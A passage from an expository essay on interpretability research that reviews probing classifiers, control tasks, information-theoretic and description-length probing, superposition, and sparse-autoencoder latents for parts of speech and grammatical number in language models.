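No choice of *A* and *b* classifies the tangled vectors correctly, but a probe with a hidden layer can. It computes softmax(*W*₂*g*(*W*₁*h*)), where *g* replaces every negative number with zero. If the two numbers in a tangled vector are *x* and *y*, then |*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*| is 2 for both nouns and −2 for both verbs, and a probe can compute this with four hidden units. The untangling happens in the probe and leaves the model's vectors unchanged, so researchers who looked only at the probe's perfect score would wrongly credit the model with it.

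Hewitt and Liang's larger probe had 1,000 hidden units and over a million weights, while their linear probe had about 46,000.

### Random tags as a control

A probe can also succeed by memorising each word's most frequent tag, if the vectors make the words easy to identify.

Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe can identify parts of speech accurately from a network that has learned nothing about context. They kept ELMo's starting vectors, which ELMo computes from a word's spelling, and passed them through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe was 96.3 percent accurate on the result, compared with 96.6 percent on the second layer of the trained ELMo. A probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the random network than on that second layer.

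Their remedy was a control task. They assigned each word form a random tag, drawn in proportion to the real tag frequencies, and used it for every occurrence of the word. "Cat", for example, might be tagged as a preposition throughout the text. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags from the same vectors. Since the random tags depend only on the identity of each word, the probe can only memorise each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

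| Vectors | Linear probe: real, random | Selectivity | Probe with a hidden layer: real, random | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 96.3, 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1, 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2, 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3, 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6, 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0, 88.2 | 8.8 |

On the first layer, the hidden units raised the probe's accuracy by a tenth of a point on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones. Most of these units were unnecessary for predicting real tags. When Hewitt and Liang cut them from 1,000 to 10, accuracy fell only to 97.2 percent on real tags but to 80.6 percent on random ones. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it did not improve this probe's selectivity.

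The two probes also made different mistakes. In phrases such as "rental equipment", where the annotators had tagged "rental" as an adjective, the linear probe tended to label the first word a noun. The larger probe was much better at these phrases, which account for the biggest share of its small advantage. But it often labelled singular names such as "Dataproducts" as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had detected separately that the word is a name and that it ends like a plural, and combined these two clues into a distinction that was not in the vectors.

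Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. It is 5.4 points higher for ELMo's second layer than for its first, although probes tag parts of speech 0.6 points more accurately from the first. Several earlier teams had found this accuracy advantage and concluded that the first layer was better for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the first layer is closer to the starting vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use its identity to predict the tag, while a probe on the second layer has to rely more on what the model has computed about the word's role.

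### Is the control fair?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is too unlike tagging. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and can be a verb in other sentences, but a control task gives it the same tag in every sentence. The ideal strategy is therefore just to look up the tag that each word had in the training sentences and guess the most common tag for any new word.

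They also ask why anyone should penalise a probe for memorising, when people learn words by memorising too. This seems the weaker complaint, because researchers use a probe to find out what information the vectors contain, not to model a speaker. A probe can memorise a tag for "cat" even if the model doesn't group "cat" with any other word. The point about "love" is harder to answer. It means that a selectivity of 26 shouldn't be read as 26 points' worth of grammar, because the two accuracies come from different kinds of task.

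Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe can learn a control task, so its score on random tags should measure the probe's own ability to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this on GPT-2 small, using two ordinary probes and a method with no separate classifier. That method placed a prefix of 200 artificial tokens before the sentence and trained their numerical values so that GPT-2 itself produced a symbol for the tag.

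The prefix was 94.3 percent accurate on real tags and 74.5 percent on random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 19.8 points, lower than that of either ordinary probe, which would suggest that the prefix memorises the most. By another check, however, it learned the least by itself. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the prefix got 13.1 percent of real tags right, barely more than the 12.6 percent from always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe got 38.8 percent and the probe with hidden units got 47.9 percent.

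The two checks disagree because the score on random tags depends on the vectors as well as the probe. With the random copy of GPT-2, accuracy on random tags fell from 74.5 to 7.7 percent for the prefix, and from 69.6 to 45.7 percent for the probe with hidden units. Training evidently makes both individual words and their classes easier to tell apart. Selectivity is still a reasonable way to choose between two probes on the same vectors. It is much harder to interpret when comparing two layers, since a layer can gain selectivity simply by encoding less information about which word it represents.

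### How much information is there to find?

Pimentel and colleagues' larger argument is that people have misunderstood what probes measure. If the question is how much a hidden state tells us about a tag, information theory already has a quantity for it, the mutual information between the tag *T* and the representation *R*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about a word's tag before seeing anything, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the vector. Nobody can calculate the second term exactly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it, because no probe can predict the tag better on average than the vector allows. A better probe gives a tighter limit, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complicated. They need not worry that it has "just learned the task", because learning the task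 from the vectors is the same as finding the information in them.

Processing a sentence can't add information about its parts of speech, and BERT almost certainly doesn't lose any. Two different sentences will practically never produce identical vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the text does, and we can know this without training a probe.

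Pimentel and colleagues then measured how much context adds to the word form. In 11 languages, they compared BERT's hidden states with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it appears. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag is 3.61 bits without either representation, 0.39 bits with the fastText vector and 0.23 bits with BERT's hidden state. Context therefore removes a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the original uncertainty. In six of the languages, BERT did no better than fastText or slightly worse. In theory, BERT's hidden states can't carry less information about the tag than fastText vectors do, so the negative results must come from probes trained on too little data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that tagging is not a very informative test, because words are not very ambiguous.

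In English, a word's fastText vector leaves some uncertainty about its part of speech, because words like "love" and "walk" can be nouns or verbs. BERT removes about two fifths of that uncertainty.

Probing could still be useful despite this, and Pimentel and colleagues don't quite say otherwise. They allow that BERT may make the information in a sentence easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly, though they don't attempt a definition themselves. Kirsh also judges explicitness by how easily information can be extracted.

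### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure how much work it takes to extract the tags. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and the tags for a collection of text, and Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, she needs −log₂ *p* bits to send a tag to which the probe assigns probability *p*. A tag with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits.

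Bob doesn't have a trained probe, however, so the message must also include the bits he needs to get one. Voita and Titov used two methods. In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the tags without a model, which takes about 5.5 bits per tag with 45 possible tags. She and Bob then train identical probes on those tags, and she uses hers to encode the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the tags. If the tags follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probe becomes accurate early and most of the tags take few bits to send. In the variational code, Alice also sends the probe's weights, and training removes the parts of the probe that would take more bits to send than they save.

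Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using the same text and kind of random tags. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a type that Hewitt and Liang had found to have very low selectivity. The bit counts in this table are for the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real, random | Bits for real tags | Bits for random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting vectors) | 93.7, 96.3 | 173,000 | 302,000 |
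| 1 | 97.5, 91.9 | 96,000 | 515,000 |
| 2 | 97.3, 89.4 | 115,000 | 717,000 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This is probably because the starting vectors contain no context, so the probe can't tell whether an ambiguous word like "love" is a noun or a verb, while each word always has the same random tag. The real tags still took fewer bits, 173,000 compared with 302,000 for the random tags, because the probe had to learn the random tags word by word.

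The variational code gave similar totals. It also produced much smaller probes for real tags than for random ones. For vectors from the first layer, training kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones. A small probe and a small amount of training data are both signs of a strong regularity in the vectors.

By this measure the first layer is better than the second for parts of speech, which agrees with accuracy but not with selectivity. Selectivity favored the second layer because random tags took far more bits to encode from that layer, where the word itself was harder to identify. Accuracy is a poor guide to such small differences. Changing the random seed for the probe's training reversed the order of the two layers on accuracy but not on bits.

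Voita and Titov also replaced everything above layer 0 with random matrices, using a larger collection of text. Encoding the tags took 462,000 bits with the starting vectors, 294,000 with the random layers and 192,000 with the first trained layer. Mixing in neighbouring words therefore makes the tags much easier to predict, even when the model hasn't learned how to mix them. Training saved a further 102,000 bits, which is better evidence of learned grammar than 97 percent accuracy is.

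Description length is the closest this literature comes to measuring Kirsh's immediacy. Both depend on the reader, which Steiner disliked. A probe with hidden layers may encode the tags in few bits by using a nonlinear pattern that a linear probe can't find. A short description length therefore shows that the tags follow some simple rule in the vectors, but that rule may not be a weighted sum.

### From BERT's layers to newer models

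Probes have also led to the popular view that language models process language in stages. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reported that BERT's layers follow the same order as an older language-processing system, with part-of-speech tagging first, then parsing, finding names, working out who did what to whom, and finally working out which expressions refer to the same thing.

Later work complicates this picture. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and in the multilingual version, but a closer look at tagging showed that the steps are not neatly separated. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) used a probe that also accounts for a token's position in the sentence, the stage of training and the random seed. They found regularities stronger than the one for depth, and doubt that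 depth is the right way to explain how BERT works.

Part-of-speech information doesn't always peak in the early layers, either. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, probed seven models on six languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiXhosa. Selectivity for part-of-speech tags was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones, levelled off deeper in the network and dipped slightly at the end. This suggests that parts of speech are represented in the later half of the network, but selectivity also rises when word identity fades, so some of the increase may be unrelated to word classes.

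The broadest recent study of this kind is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which probed every layer of 25 models released up to 2024, from BERT and GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, in up to six languages. At each layer, one set of probes predicted a word's lemma (its dictionary form) and another predicted its inflection. For "walked", the lemma is "walk" and the inflection is past tense. Each set included a linear probe and a nonlinear one with 64 hidden units. Higher accuracy from the nonlinear probe would reveal information that the linear probe can't extract.

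Linear probes identified the lemma with 80 to 100 percent accuracy in the first layers. Their accuracy fell steadily in deeper layers, from 90 to 30 percent in DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Adding hidden units to the probes recovered part of the loss, so the deeper layers still held some information about the word in a nonlinear form. By contrast, linear probes identified inflection with 90 to 100 percent accuracy at every layer of nearly every model, and adding hidden units made almost no difference. Turkish was the hardest language, at 85 to 92 percent, and comparatives and superlatives were the hardest forms in all six languages.

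These probes classify inflections rather than parts of speech, but most English inflections belong to one word class, so a probe that can distinguish "past" from "plural" can usually distinguish a verb from a noun. The results therefore suggest that a weighted sum of hidden-state values is enough to read much of the information about word class throughout a modern model.

One reason for caution is that English often marks inflection in the spelling. A probe may not need much grammar to recognise "walked", especially as Li and Subramani used only the last token of any word the model had split, which is where the ending would be. "Walks" would be a harder test because the plural noun and the verb look the same.

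An earlier version of the study also compared eight tasks and reported that newer models, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, follow BERT's order. The version published in July 2026 concentrates on word identity and inflection, where the evidence fits a pipeline only loosely. In these models, inflection is as easy to read from layers near the end as from layers near the beginning, so no single layer appears to do the tagging. Even a peak at some layer would not prove that the layer computed the class, because each transformer layer adds its results to the vector it receives, and information can remain in that vector long after the step that produced it.

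The stage of training may matter as much as the depth of the layer. Li and Subramani found that the structure for inflection settles early in training, while the representations of individual words keep changing. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) followed nine tasks through two million training steps and found that the parts of the vector space used for different tasks emerge, share information for a while and later separate.

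### What readability establishes

There is strong evidence that word classes are linearly readable, and so explicit in the second of the five senses. This evidence doesn't depend on the large probes that started the argument. When Hewitt and Liang restricted a linear probe to predicting all 45 tags from just 10 weighted sums of the hidden state, it was still 97.0 percent accurate.

That result also shows how little a probe can reveal about individual units. Ten shared sums for 45 tags are far from a separate component for each class. A linear probe can use all 1,024 numbers, so its success doesn't show whether the class is encoded in one of them or spread over hundreds.

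A classifier can read a word's class from hidden states even if they don't represent the class separately from the word. The linear probe that read real tags with 97 percent accuracy also read random ones with 71 percent accuracy, and ELMo presumably has no category for words that happened to get the same random tag. The shorter messages for real tags make it unlikely that the probe only adds up clues to individual words. But the experiments average over all words, most of which are unambiguous, so they provide little evidence about whether the noun and verb uses of "walk" differ in the same way as those of "dance".

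Li and Subramani tested steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state to change one of its properties. In some of the models, most of the variation among middle-layer vectors lies in very few dimensions. Steering was less effective in those layers, although probes detected inflection there as accurately as ever. A direction that works for reading a property may therefore work poorly for changing it. Probe scores cannot settle whether a model relies on part of speech at all, so researchers have begun testing this by removing the information.

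## Whether single internal features correspond to parts of speech

The success of linear probes does not show whether a word class is explicit in the third sense, meaning that it has its own unit inside the model. Researchers first looked for such units among neurons, the individual numbers that a network computes at each layer. More recently they have looked among the features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds in the hidden states.

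Studies of individual neurons have found information about nouns spread across many neurons rather than held in a single one. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranked the neurons of machine translation networks by how much they helped a classifier predict each tag. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen neurons, while the end-of-sentence mark and question adverbs such as "where" took fewer than ten. A classifier that used only the lowest-ranked neurons still worked, though less well, so the information was not confined to a small set of neurons. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that closed-class words also took fewer neurons than nouns and adjectives in language models.

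### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, computer code and people's names.

One cause is that the axes of a vector space are arbitrary, as in the rotated toy vectors, where each number depended on both the word and its class. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give an example with three numbers, in which a network might encode "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). It might equally encode them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), in which case every neuron responds to all three properties. If the later steps are purely linear, they can compensate exactly and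 produce the same output. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps that treat each number separately, which favours aligning properties with neurons during training, but only to some extent.

The other proposed cause is a shortage of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if a network needs more features than it has neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this case using small networks and artificial data. It found that the networks could store extra features along directions that were not at right angles to each other, provided that few of the features were active at once.

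Suppose a network has two neurons to record whether a text is about food, about music or in French. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for food, (−0.5, 0.87) for music and (−0.5, −0.87) for French. The first neuron's value changes with all three features, so that neuron is polysemantic. If a text is only about food, its positions along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can recover the right answer by ignoring negative values. If the text is about food and music, the positions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the signal is weaker but the answer is still correct. If all three features are present, the vectors add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. This method works only because most texts have few of the features.

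It isn't obvious what this theory predicts for parts of speech. A word in a sentence normally belongs to one class, so "noun" and "verb" features would rarely be active on the same word and could share space with little interference. But *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that superposition suits rare features and that frequent ones may need cleaner directions, and nouns make up about a sixth of ordinary English text. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model is short of room, since rotating the axes would produce them too, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions against that inference.

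### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the model's features lie along directions that don't match its neurons, a sparse autoencoder may be able to find those directions without any labels. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the hidden state from that list. Each position in the list is called a latent and has its own direction in the original space. The rebuilt hidden state is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that latent is active.

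Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, at OpenAI, popularised a simple way to keep the list sparse. For a hidden state *x*, the encoder and decoder compute

*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

The table *E* holds one set of weights for each latent, *D* holds the latents' directions, and *b* is a constant vector. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between the original and the copy:

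*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

An older method keeps every positive value but adds a penalty for the total size of *z*. This also makes most latents inactive, but it shrinks the values of those that remain active.

In the toy example, suppose *E* and *D* both use the three directions for food, music and French, *b* is zero, and TopK keeps only the strongest latent. The hidden state (−1, 1.73) then gives scores of −1 for food, 2 for music and −1 for French. TopK leaves (0, 2, 0), so one active latent with a clear meaning, music, replaces the two polysemantic numbers in the hidden state. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original vector apart from rounding.

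Without the limit on active latents, the autoencoder could copy each neuron into a latent and learn nothing. Too strict a limit can be just as uninformative. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large autoencoder with one active latent at a time could reconstruct every hidden state perfectly by giving each its own latent, without finding any structure. A low error therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents are meaningful. In practice, the error also isn't negligible. When they replaced GPT-4's hidden states at one layer with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model's predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

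Latents are nevertheless better candidates than neurons. Gao and colleagues tested 61 yes-or-no properties of text by training a tiny classifier on each latent by itself. Picking the best latent for each property gave substantially better results than picking the best component of the hidden state.

### Searching for a noun latent

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, tested whether latents match word classes. They used a ready-made sparse autoencoder (SAE) that expands each of Llama-3-8B's hidden states from 4,096 numbers to 131,072 latents. Their text was GUM, a collection of about 14,000 English sentences from news, blogs, academic writing and other sources, in which every word is hand-labelled with one of the 17 Universal Dependencies tags. They took the hidden states from layer 30, close to the output, and used the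 first token of any word split into several. A total of 130,246 latents were active at least once.

For each tag, they trained a linear probe to separate the words with that tag from all other words. The probe has one weight for each latent, and training penalized the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The latents can then be ranked by weight, with the largest positive weights counting most in favour of the tag.

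Bondielli and colleagues then went down the ranking until they had enough latents to cover the class:

coverage(*k*) = (words of the class on which at least one of the top *k* latents is active) ÷ (all words of the class)

The size of the group is the smallest *k* for which the top *k* latents together reach 95 percent coverage. Suppose a text contains 20 adjectives. The top latent is active on 12 of them, the second on 5 more, the third on no new ones, and the fourth on 2 more. Coverage is then 19 out of 20, or 95 percent, so the group has four latents. It includes the third, which added no coverage, because the procedure adds latents in ranked order and doesn't search for the smallest set that reaches 95 percent.

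If there were a noun latent, the noun group would have one member. It had 34.

| Class | Latents with a non-zero weight | Latents in the 95% group | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 10,043 | 34 | 0.336 |
| Verb | 7,404 | 52 | 0.303 |
| Adjective | 8,877 | 81 | 0.305 |
| Adverb | 5,218 | 72 | 0.217 |
| Preposition or postposition | 6,511 | 16 | 0.350 |
| Pronoun | 2,623 | 20 | 0.225 |
| Determiner | 2,647 | 11 | 0.350 |
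| Coordinating conjunction | 645 | 4 | 0.261 |

Each of the eight closed classes had a smaller group of latents (4 to 28) than any of the six open classes (34 to 81). The closed classes also came closest to having a single dedicated latent. In the determiner probe, one latent had a weight of about 5.5, far above any other. Among the open classes, only verbs had one latent that clearly outweighed the rest, with a weight of about 2.2. For adjectives, no latent had a weight above 0.80.

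Together the 17 groups contain 498 different latents, fewer than half a percent of those that were active, and 12 percent of the 498 belong to more than one group. A classifier that chose among all 17 tags using only these latents was 87 percent accurate, which Bondielli and colleagues describe as comparable to a classifier with the full set. Accuracy fell to 69 percent when they replaced half of the 498 with randomly chosen latents, and to 24 percent when they replaced all of them. This comparison is lenient because most latents are inactive on nearly every word, so a random selection gives a classifier little information for any task. Replacing the 498 with latents that are active equally often would have been a harder test.

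Coverage also doesn't measure how often a latent is active on words outside the class, so a latent active on every English word would cover any class by itself. Bondielli and colleagues therefore calculated a distinctiveness score on held-out sentences. For each class, the score is the rate at which the class's own group of latents is active on its words, divided by the sum of the rates for all 17 groups on those words. The score would be 1 if no other group were active on those words and about 0.06 if all the groups were active equally often. The average was 0.27.

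The noun group was active on 94.9 percent of nouns. Dividing 0.949 by the score of 0.336 gives 2.8, so nouns activated nearly three groups on average, about two of which were for other parts of speech. Adverbs activated more than four groups on average. Anyone who used these groups as tags would find the right tag almost every time, but usually along with several wrong ones.

Bondielli and colleagues found the same thing in very simple sentences. They put 160 nouns and 20 verbs into frames such as "I see the dog", and counted a group of latents as predicting its class whenever any latent in the group was active. This method found 94 percent of the correct classes, but only 19 percent of its predictions were right. Some latents responded to the first word of a sentence regardless of its class. When the sentence began with "1.", those latents were active on the number instead of on "I".

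### Word classes or individual words

The noun group could consist of latents for nouns in general or of latents for particular kinds of noun that together cover most of the class. Bondielli and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random tag for each word form, a control from Hewitt and Liang, to estimate how well a probe could do by recognising words. They also trained probes on the hidden states themselves and on the model's starting vectors. The second column of results gives macro F1, which scores each tag on both missed words and false alarms, then averages the scores over the 17 tags so that rare tags count as much as common ones.

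| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents at layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Latents at layer 30, random tags | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Hidden states at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Starting vectors, without context | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 34-point gap between real and random tags that the identity of the word plays only a minor role. The last row makes that hard to accept, because a starting vector depends only on the token, yet it predicts the tag as well as the latents do after thirty layers of processing. The random tags rule out that the probe learns each word separately, but it could still rely on similarities between word forms, such as those between "cat" and "mango", which are already present in the table of starting vectors.

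The hidden states at layer 30 do contain more than that, since probes read them with 92 percent accuracy. The probe on latents made more errors, 12 percent compared with 8, but it read only about an eighth as many numbers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference. Overall accuracy also isn't enough to tell whether the missing information came from context, because probes with equal scores can make different mistakes. The starting vector for "drink" can't distinguish the noun from the verb, whereas the latents might do so and then fail on other words. A separate score for ambiguous words would help to settle this. The verb group tended to be active on nouns that share their form with a verb, as in "the drink", which suggests that the latents partly depend on the word itself rather than its use in the sentence.

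Bondielli and colleagues are more cautious about the difference between open and closed classes. They accept that the number of latents in a class's group mainly reflects how varied its words are and is not direct evidence of how abstractly the model represents the class. A handful of conjunctions makes up nearly all the coordinating conjunctions in English text, so four latents could cover that class even if each responded to one word. In their simple sentences, the determiner latents behaved identically across sentences when the determiner was always "the", and varied only when the sentences included "a", "an" and plurals with no determiner.

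Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the words in each class are the same at every layer, but the ranking of the classes by number of latents changes. At layer 2, the noun group had 12 latents and the preposition group had 71. At layer 15 they were nearly equal, at 38 and 35, and by layer 30 the noun group was twice the size of the preposition group. The total number of latents in the groups barely changed, from 530 to 498. Bondielli and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but the counts for individual classes were much less stable. The early noun group may be small because its latents are broad. Average distinctiveness at layer 2 was only 0.15, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found latents in the early layers of another model that respond to content words of all kinds.

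Layer 30 is a complicated case because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, which is why Gao and colleagues chose earlier ones. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each latent's weights with the input and output vocabularies of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Bondielli and colleagues' model. In the early layers, many latents were tuned to recognise particular input tokens. In the late layers, many pushed the model towards particular output tokens, and by the final layer more than half did so. A latent that is active on "the" near the end of the model could therefore encode a prediction that a noun or an adjective comes next. Its activity would then be strong evidence that the current word is a determiner, even though the latent would not represent determiners as a class.

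Liu and Deng also switched latents off. They paired each latent that seemed to promote a group of related tokens with one from the same layer that did not. Switching off the latent that seemed to promote related tokens had the larger effect on the predicted token in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer. A single latent can therefore affect a model's output. Bondielli and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the 498, and they state that probe weights are not causal evidence.

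### Latents for singular and plural

Grammatical number, the difference between "dog" and "dogs", is a much narrower property than word class, and its effect is easy to measure because a plural subject takes "are" and a singular one takes "is". Solinsky and Pakhomov used this agreement to look for number latents and to find out whether models use them. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, and trained autoencoders on its starting vectors and layer outputs. They then looked at the starting vectors of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

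They used pairs of sentences, such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park", and selected latents whose values hardly overlapped between the singular and plural versions. Then they measured how much the model preferred singular verbs, using 367 pairs such as "says" and "say". For each verb pair they calculated ln(*P*(singular) / *P*(plural)), which is positive when the singular form is more probable, and they combined the results, giving more weight to the more probable verbs.

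The causal test was to run the plural sentence but give one latent on the noun the value it had in the singular sentence. The strength of the effect is

(preference after the change − preference in the plural sentence) ÷ (preference in the singular sentence − preference in the plural sentence)

If the preference is −2 in the plural sentence and 2 in the singular one, and the change raises the plural sentence's preference to 0, the strength is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A strength of 1 would mean that the latent alone accounts for the whole difference. The reverse calculation measures how well a latent makes a singular sentence plural. These are the results for latents in the starting vectors, with sentences like "The man in the park".

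| Model | Latents with a strength above 0.2 | Strongest latent, plural to singular | Same latent, singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Almost all of these latents had high values for plural nouns and low values for singular ones. Across the three models and three kinds of sentence, Solinsky and Pakhomov found only one latent in the starting vectors that showed the reverse pattern. They conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. Linguists call this kind of contrast privative. English spelling also marks only the plural, as in "dog" and "dogs".

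In Pythia, several latents represented plurality. One was strongest for people, such as "women" and "farmers", another for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third for words to do with art, learning and religion. In each of the larger models, a single latent was dominant in all three kinds of sentence.

Solinsky and Pakhomov traced the plural signal through Pythia's layers. A latent in the output of the first multilayer perceptron was highly active on plural nouns. Attention carried the information to the last word before the verb, where another latent raised the probability of plural verb forms. Setting the first latent in a plural sentence to its singular value moved the second about 75 percent of the way to its own singular value. The model also spread the plural signal over the words between the noun and the verb. This seems to explain some of its mistakes with openings such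 as "The lawyers that the minister", where the next verb should agree with "minister" but the plural signal from "lawyers" interferes.

This is the kind of evidence that the fifth sense of "explicit" requires, but an intervention can make a latent do something that the model doesn't ordinarily use it for. One latent strongly promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov raised it artificially at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees". Without the intervention, its value there followed the number of "dog", although the next verb has to agree with "man". Conversely, Pythia had more latents that distinguished plural nouns than latents that affected the verb.

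The comparison with word class is limited because number is easier to detect. "Dog" and "dogs" are different tokens with different starting vectors, so a latent can detect the plural from the word form alone. A word like "deer" would be harder, because it has one form for both numbers, just as "walk" has one form for both classes. Solinsky and Pakhomov also left out words that are often both noun and verb, to keep their measurements clean. They selected latents by their effect on the verb, whereas Bondielli and colleagues selected them by how well they predicted a tag. Being a noun has no single consequence comparable to the choice between "is" and "are".

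### Are the latents worth having?

If latents were the true units of a model's representations, a probe trained on latents should beat one trained on raw hidden states, at least when training data is scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page. Their latent probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including linear probes and small neural networks.

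For fairness, the comparison simulated a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. If latent probes are useful, adding them to the choices should improve the researcher's final results. With plenty of data, the researcher chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the final results were very slightly worse. Adding latent probes also failed to improve results when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. In a direct comparison, latent probes did better on 2.2 percent of the datasets. They did better more often when they could combine information from all the tokens in a text, but that advantage shrank by more than half once ordinary probes could do so too.

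Latent probes were also less robust to changes in the text. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", one latent ranked English texts with the phrase above those without it 99 percent of the time. In French translations the figure was 64 percent, with 50 percent expected from guessing, and the latent was not active on the French phrase at all. This suggests that it was closer to a latent for two English words than to one for a concept. The same doubt applies to the noun group.

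Bondielli and colleagues don't dispute any of this. Their latents did slightly worse than the hidden states, and they say they are not proposing autoencoders as better probes. They claim that a probe on hidden states produces one direction for "noun", whereas latents break it into parts that one can examine separately. Kantamneni and colleagues concede a version of this point. They also found a latent that was active on ungrammatical sentences and helped them spot errors in a well-known set of grammaticality judgements, although an ordinary probe could find the errors too.

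The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Whether a part of speech has its own unit is a question about location, and a method can locate information well while losing some of it. But the locations are informative only if they belong to the model and were not created by the autoencoder.

The evidence on that point is mixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, only 30 percent of the latents in one autoencoder had a close match in the other. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so an interpretable latent may not appear again when training starts from different weights. Paulo and Belrose describe the latents as a useful way to divide up the space, not as a list of the features the model really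 uses. Bondielli and colleagues used a single autoencoder of the same size on the same model, but theirs took hidden states as input, while Paulo and Belrose's took the output of a multilayer perceptron.

Later work suggests that the instability is less damaging than it looked. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of them. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing hidden states and preserving the model's predictions, and were more often described in terms of phrases, constructions and grammatical roles. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of the vector space in each autoencoder, although the way they divided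 it changed.

There may be no single correct division for word classes either. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that each type of autoencoder has built-in assumptions about the shape of the concepts it can find. TopK, which Bondielli and colleagues used, works best if every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. If "noun" occupies many dimensions and "and" only one, the autoencoder will have to split "noun" into several latents. Larger autoencoders also tend to split a smaller autoencoder's latent into several more specific latents. The count of 34 noun latents therefore depends on the autoencoder as much as on Llama, and a different autoencoder could well have found 10 or 100 in the same hidden states.

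## Separating the category "verb" from the word "walk"

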